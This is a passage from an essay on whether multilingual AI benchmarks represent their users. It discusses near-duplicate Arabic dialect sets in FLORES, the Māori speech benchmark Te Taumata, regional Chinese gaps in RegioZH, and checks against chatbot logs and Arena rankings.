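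*Omnilingual MT* (2026), a project to translate 1,600 languages, uses this benchmark along with FLORES and a part of the Bible excluded from training. The Bible is available in far more languages than any benchmark, but it is a single work with its own subjects and style, so a good score on it may be weak evidence of how well a system translates text messages.

### Arabic dialects that barely differ

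FLORES has separate versions for several Arabic dialects, but users complained on its public project page that the Mesopotamian, Ta'izzi-Adeni (Yemeni), Najdi (central Saudi) and Moroccan versions were nearly identical to Standard Arabic. Abdulmumin and colleagues list these complaints, along with others that the Cantonese version was Mandarin in traditional characters and that nobody had specified which spelling or variety the Lombard and Sardinian versions used.

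*No Language Left Behind* had measured the problem for six Arabic dialects. The table's third column gives the average share of words in a dialect sentence that don't appear in the matching Standard Arabic sentence. The last column gives the BLEU score between the two versions, where 100 means identical.

| Dialect version | How translators made it | Words not in the Standard Arabic sentence | BLEU against Standard Arabic |
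|---|---|---|---|
| Najdi | Adapted from Standard Arabic | 3% | 94.8 |
| Ta'izzi-Adeni | Adapted from Standard Arabic | 16% | 73.2 |
| Mesopotamian | Adapted from Standard Arabic | 23% | 61.8 |
| Tunisian | Adapted from Standard Arabic | 32% | 50.5 |
| Egyptian | Translated from English | 37% | 41.9 |
| South Levantine | Translated from English | 42% | 32.6 |

A system that ignored the request for Najdi and produced the Standard Arabic version would score about 95 out of 100, so the Najdi test is almost a second test of Standard Arabic.

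*No Language Left Behind* explains that Arabic speakers use Standard Arabic for technical and educational subjects and their dialect for casual ones, so a formal sentence in any dialect will share many words with the standard. This is a good reason to test dialects on conversation instead of encyclopedic text. Subject matter can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Egyptian and South Levantine translators worked on the same subjects and still used different words about 40% of the time. The translation procedure probably matters too, since a translator who adapts a Standard Arabic sentence can leave most of it unchanged, while one who starts from English has to choose every word.

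Najdi may also be closer to Standard Arabic than other dialects are. *DialectalArabicMMLU* found that its Saudi translations shared more words with Standard Arabic than those in any other dialect, although an earlier comparison had placed Saudi Arabic much further from it. Having Najdi speakers translate the same sentences directly from English would show how much of the similarity comes from the translation procedure.

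### Te Taumata

The Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media built its speech recognition benchmark, Te Taumata, by first deciding whose speech its recogniser should handle, then looking for recordings of those people in its own archive. Duncan and colleagues divided the benchmark into parts so that they could score each kind of speech separately.

| Part | Speakers | Why Te Hiku Media included them |
|---|---|---|
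| Native Sound | Four elders born before 1930 | They learned Māori mainly without the influence of English at home |
| Younger Māori speakers | Three men and three women, two under 30 and four aged 31 to 65 | They include people who learned Māori as children in immersion schools and people who learned it later |
| New Zealand English | Four men and four women aged 31 to 65 | Recognisers trained on other kinds of English handle the accent poorly |
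| Code-switching | Ten men and three women, all over 31 | Switching between Māori and English is common in conversation |

These speakers add up to 31, but the paper gives a total of 37. The difference is probably because the team chose six younger speakers for each of the two ways of learning the language. The elders included people who had been active in education, broadcasting or politics and people who mainly spoke Māori at home.

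The elders talk about their childhoods, going to war, and plants that people once used to ease pain. The younger speakers discuss politics, healthcare and entertainment. People interrupt each other, and many turns are only a word or two, such as *āe* (yes). In FLEURS, by contrast, people read prepared sentences aloud.

| | Te Taumata | Māori data in FLEURS |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 37 | 4 |
| Sentences | 4,835 | 1,211 |
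| Different sentences | 4,588 | 421 |
| Words | 89,277 | 30,794 |
| Different words | 6,402 | 2,033 |

The last row exaggerates the difference in vocabulary, because a longer text nearly always contains more different words. The number of different sentences is a better comparison, because FLEURS reaches its total of 1,211 by having speakers repeat 421 different sentences.

Te Hiku Media scores its recogniser by word error rate, which is the number of words it adds, drops or gets wrong, divided by the number in the correct transcript. The rate on Te Taumata fell from 27% with the first model to 10% with the latest one in the paper. The recogniser improved steadily on the elders' speech but recently got slightly worse on code-switching and on younger people who had spoken Māori since childhood. Duncan and colleagues accepted the loss because the elders' speech was the priority. They might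 have missed this trade-off without separate scores for each kind of speech.

Several of the benchmark's gaps come from the archive. Most of its Māori is from the far north of the country, where the station is based. The Māori recordings have 2.1 hours of women's speech and 2.3 of men's, but men speak for 3.2 of the 4.2 hours in the code-switching part, because those recordings come from meetings and gatherings where men traditionally do most of the talking. The English part has equal numbers of men and women, but men speak for about four-fifths of the time. It has no speakers under 31.

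Four elders are also a small sample of their generation. Thousands of sentences precisely measure how well the recogniser handles those four people's speech, but the recogniser could still do worse on an elder from another part of the country.

### Whose lives the questions describe

*Global PIQA*'s question writers were mostly researchers, but the organisers asked them for questions that an average native speaker could answer, and suggested subjects such as local food, religion, folklore and art. One Vietnamese question, for example, is about what water puppets are made of. *Global PIQA* describes its questions as "snapshots" specific to the people who wrote them, not necessarily representative of entire cultures, and warns that they may include stereotypes.

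The organisers gave culturally specific questions priority in the final selection, which tilted the set further towards local content. In the first version, 59.9% of the final questions were culturally specific. This is a sensible way to find out what models don't know about a place. But people also ask models for help with spreadsheets and school essays, so a score on this mixture is a poor estimate of how often a Vietnamese speaker would get a useful answer.

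*Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) distinguishes between source users, whose content and judgements go into a benchmark, and target users, whose needs the scores are supposed to reflect. Its example is a medical benchmark built from professional exam questions and used to evaluate systems for clinicians in many healthcare settings. The benchmark's documentation may explain where the questions came from but not how the scores apply to any of those settings.

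One study examined 16 datasets, made up of 11 text benchmarks and five collections of captioned images. All 16 documented their source users in enough detail for others to check, but none did so for target users. Most of the 16 are well-known English datasets, so this doesn't show that low-resource benchmarks have the same fault. The audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues, which covered 51 multilingual benchmarks, is more relevant. Only 8 of the 51 reported annotators' demographics, such as geographic origin or education, and researchers were the most common creators.

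Scoring rules can favour some users as well. Nayeem and Rafiei took correct answers from DROP, an English reading test, and rewrote them using another valid spelling, date format or time format. The share the official scoring program accepted as exact matches fell from 100% to 33%. They had few suitable answers to test, so the true drop could be anywhere from 36 to 92 points.

In the Māori case, Te Hiku Media knew its target users, who had asked for captions and for transcripts of old recordings, and it chose source users to match. *Global PIQA*'s organisers chose the source users, and anyone who cites a score has to decide which target users it applies to.

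### Gaps within one language

*RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much region can matter. Annotators in five Chinese-speaking places wrote 2,607 multiple-choice questions, each about a conversation that contains a local idiom, slang term, polite formula or similar expression. Three specialists in Chinese linguistics reviewed every question. A question can have several correct answers, and a model gets credit only if it selects all of them and no others.

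The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The best model in each row is either DeepSeek-V3.1 or GPT-5.1, and the last column is the human score minus that model's score.

| Where the expressions come from | Average of 11 models | Best model | People | Best model's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 60.9 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 1.5 |
| Mainland China | 58.1 | 81.0 | 85.6 | 4.6 |
| Malaysia | 54.2 | 73.6 | 78.1 | 4.5 |
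| Hong Kong | 39.4 | 80.8 | 81.5 | 0.7 |
| Singapore | 31.5 | 57.7 | 79.5 | 21.8 |

Models score 29 points higher on average for Taiwan than for Singapore. Differences in question difficulty explain little of this gap, since people's scores differ by only 4 points. But the averages include several small, weak models. The best model nearly matches people on Hong Kong's expressions, many of which are in Cantonese, but still has serious trouble with Singapore's.

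Which model does better also depends on the region. GPT-5.1 beat DeepSeek-V3.1 by 2 points on mainland expressions and by 15 on Singaporean ones, but lost by 19 on those from Hong Kong. A benchmark of mainland Chinese would therefore be little help in choosing a model for Hong Kong users. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may have different weaknesses.

Zheng and colleagues say their questions are a diagnostic sample and don't measure overall proficiency in Chinese. They looked for expressions with local meanings, so GPT-5.1 would probably handle far more than 58% of ordinary requests from Singaporeans. The study is good evidence that a single score for a language can hide large regional gaps, even for a language with a huge amount of text online.

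A small benchmark can't reveal gaps in a model's accuracy between regions unless they are very large. With 50 questions from each of two regions, a builder could reliably detect only gaps of about 25 points or more. *Global PIQA*'s mixed Swahili set therefore can't show whether a model serves Kenya better than Tanzania.

### Checking against what people ask

The most direct way to check whether a benchmark is representative is to compare it with records of what people ask. Wu and colleagues used a language model to sort 10,000 requests in each of six languages by type, drawing on two public collections of chatbot conversations. Writing tasks were the most common type in every language, at 30% to 45% of requests. Translation made up 5% to 6% of requests in the languages other than English, and maths made up 3% to 7% in all six.

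Two-thirds of the papers that Wu and colleagues reviewed tested whether a model could choose or label something, and under a quarter tested whether it could produce text. *Global PIQA* is in the first group.

However, the six languages were English, Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian, and both websites mainly serve research. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the requests may not reflect the interests of the general population. In low-resource languages, chatbot logs may also leave out requests that people have stopped making because the answers were poor. For example, Yoruba speakers who get bad answers in Yoruba may switch to English or give up.

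Builders could instead ask a few dozen speakers of different ages and regions to spend a week writing down everything they would have liked to ask in their own language. The Karya workers did something similar for health when they wrote questions they would ask a doctor or pharmacist. Such a survey would also provide the weights for correcting an uneven test.

### Comparing scores with speakers' ratings

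Another check is whether speakers prefer the models that do well on a benchmark. Wu and colleagues compared the rankings of 30 models on several benchmarks with their rankings on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers. For Chinese, the rank correlation was 0.47 for a machine-translated MMLU, 0.49 for Global MMLU, and 0.68 for CMMLU, which consists of real Chinese exam questions.

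Wu and colleagues conclude that localised benchmarks are crucial. Their result suggests this, but it comes from one language, and with only 30 models the correlations are imprecise. The rough 95% intervals are 0.43 to 0.84 for CMMLU and 0.14 to 0.71 for the machine-translated MMLU. Because the same models took both tests, the overlap between these intervals doesn't rule out a real difference, but they report no statistical test of the difference.

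Their other results make it harder to treat this correlation as a measure of representativeness. For Chinese, the highest correlation was 0.86, for the translated school maths problems of MGSM, and a machine-translated set of American science questions reached 0.82. Both were higher than the figures for the local exams, though school maths problems don't represent how people use Chinese. The maths problems probably correlate well with voters' preferences because models that reason better also tend to give answers that voters like. A high correlation means that a benchmark is useful for predicting which model people will prefer, even if its questions are nothing like the ones they ask.

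Ratings for low-resource languages also have to come from local speakers, like the votes that Karya's workers gave in India. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) points out that Arena rankings were not designed with classrooms in the Global South in mind, so they are a poor basis for choosing an AI tutor there.

### Testing the finished product

Uppadhyay and colleagues argue that evaluators should also test products, users' experience and real-world effects, because a model's scores can't show how a system behaves once people use it. For Te Hiku Media's recogniser, evaluators could compare how long a transcriber takes to correct its output with how long it takes to type out the recording from scratch. If a lower word error rate on Te Taumata reliably meant less correction time, that would be much better evidence for the benchmark than any argument about its contents.

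Each of these tests covers only one product, and a failure may come from a poor microphone or a confusing menu. The tests would also be very expensive to repeat in a hundred languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues acknowledge a tension between covering many languages, which takes standard procedures, and representing one language well, which takes close work with its speakers. They would rather let evaluations vary from place to place than make them uniform.

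### A narrow test for a chosen purpose

Duncan and colleagues have a strong reply to the complaint that a small benchmark leaves out most of the language. They built their benchmark to help the Māori language recover, and want the recogniser to learn a way of speaking that later learners can aspire to. About 71,000 people speak Māori very well, and the largest groups of speakers are people who learned it later in life and younger people who grew up with it. A sample of 37 speakers in proportion to these numbers would be more representative, but it would probably include nobody born before 1930, which would make it much less useful for making the elders' recordings searchable.

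On this view, a benchmark should represent whatever its builders want to achieve, and how common each kind of speech is today matters only if reflecting that is part of the goal. This is convincing when the people who choose the goal also use the tools, but less so when other people get worse results. Duncan and colleagues say that younger speakers and second-language learners are the most likely to use speech technology, yet the recogniser got slightly worse for younger first-language speakers and for people who switch between languages. A radio station that answers to its local tribes has more right to make that trade-off than an outside company would, but it can't make it on behalf of every Māori speaker.

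The defence also applies only to claims about the chosen purpose. Te Hiku Media can use the Native Sound score to decide whether a new model transcribes its elders better. A company that quoted the overall score as its accuracy "in Māori" would be making a claim about speakers in other regions, whom the benchmark barely covers. Duncan and colleagues plan to add more dialects so that the scores can also show how well the recogniser works for Māori speakers elsewhere in the country.
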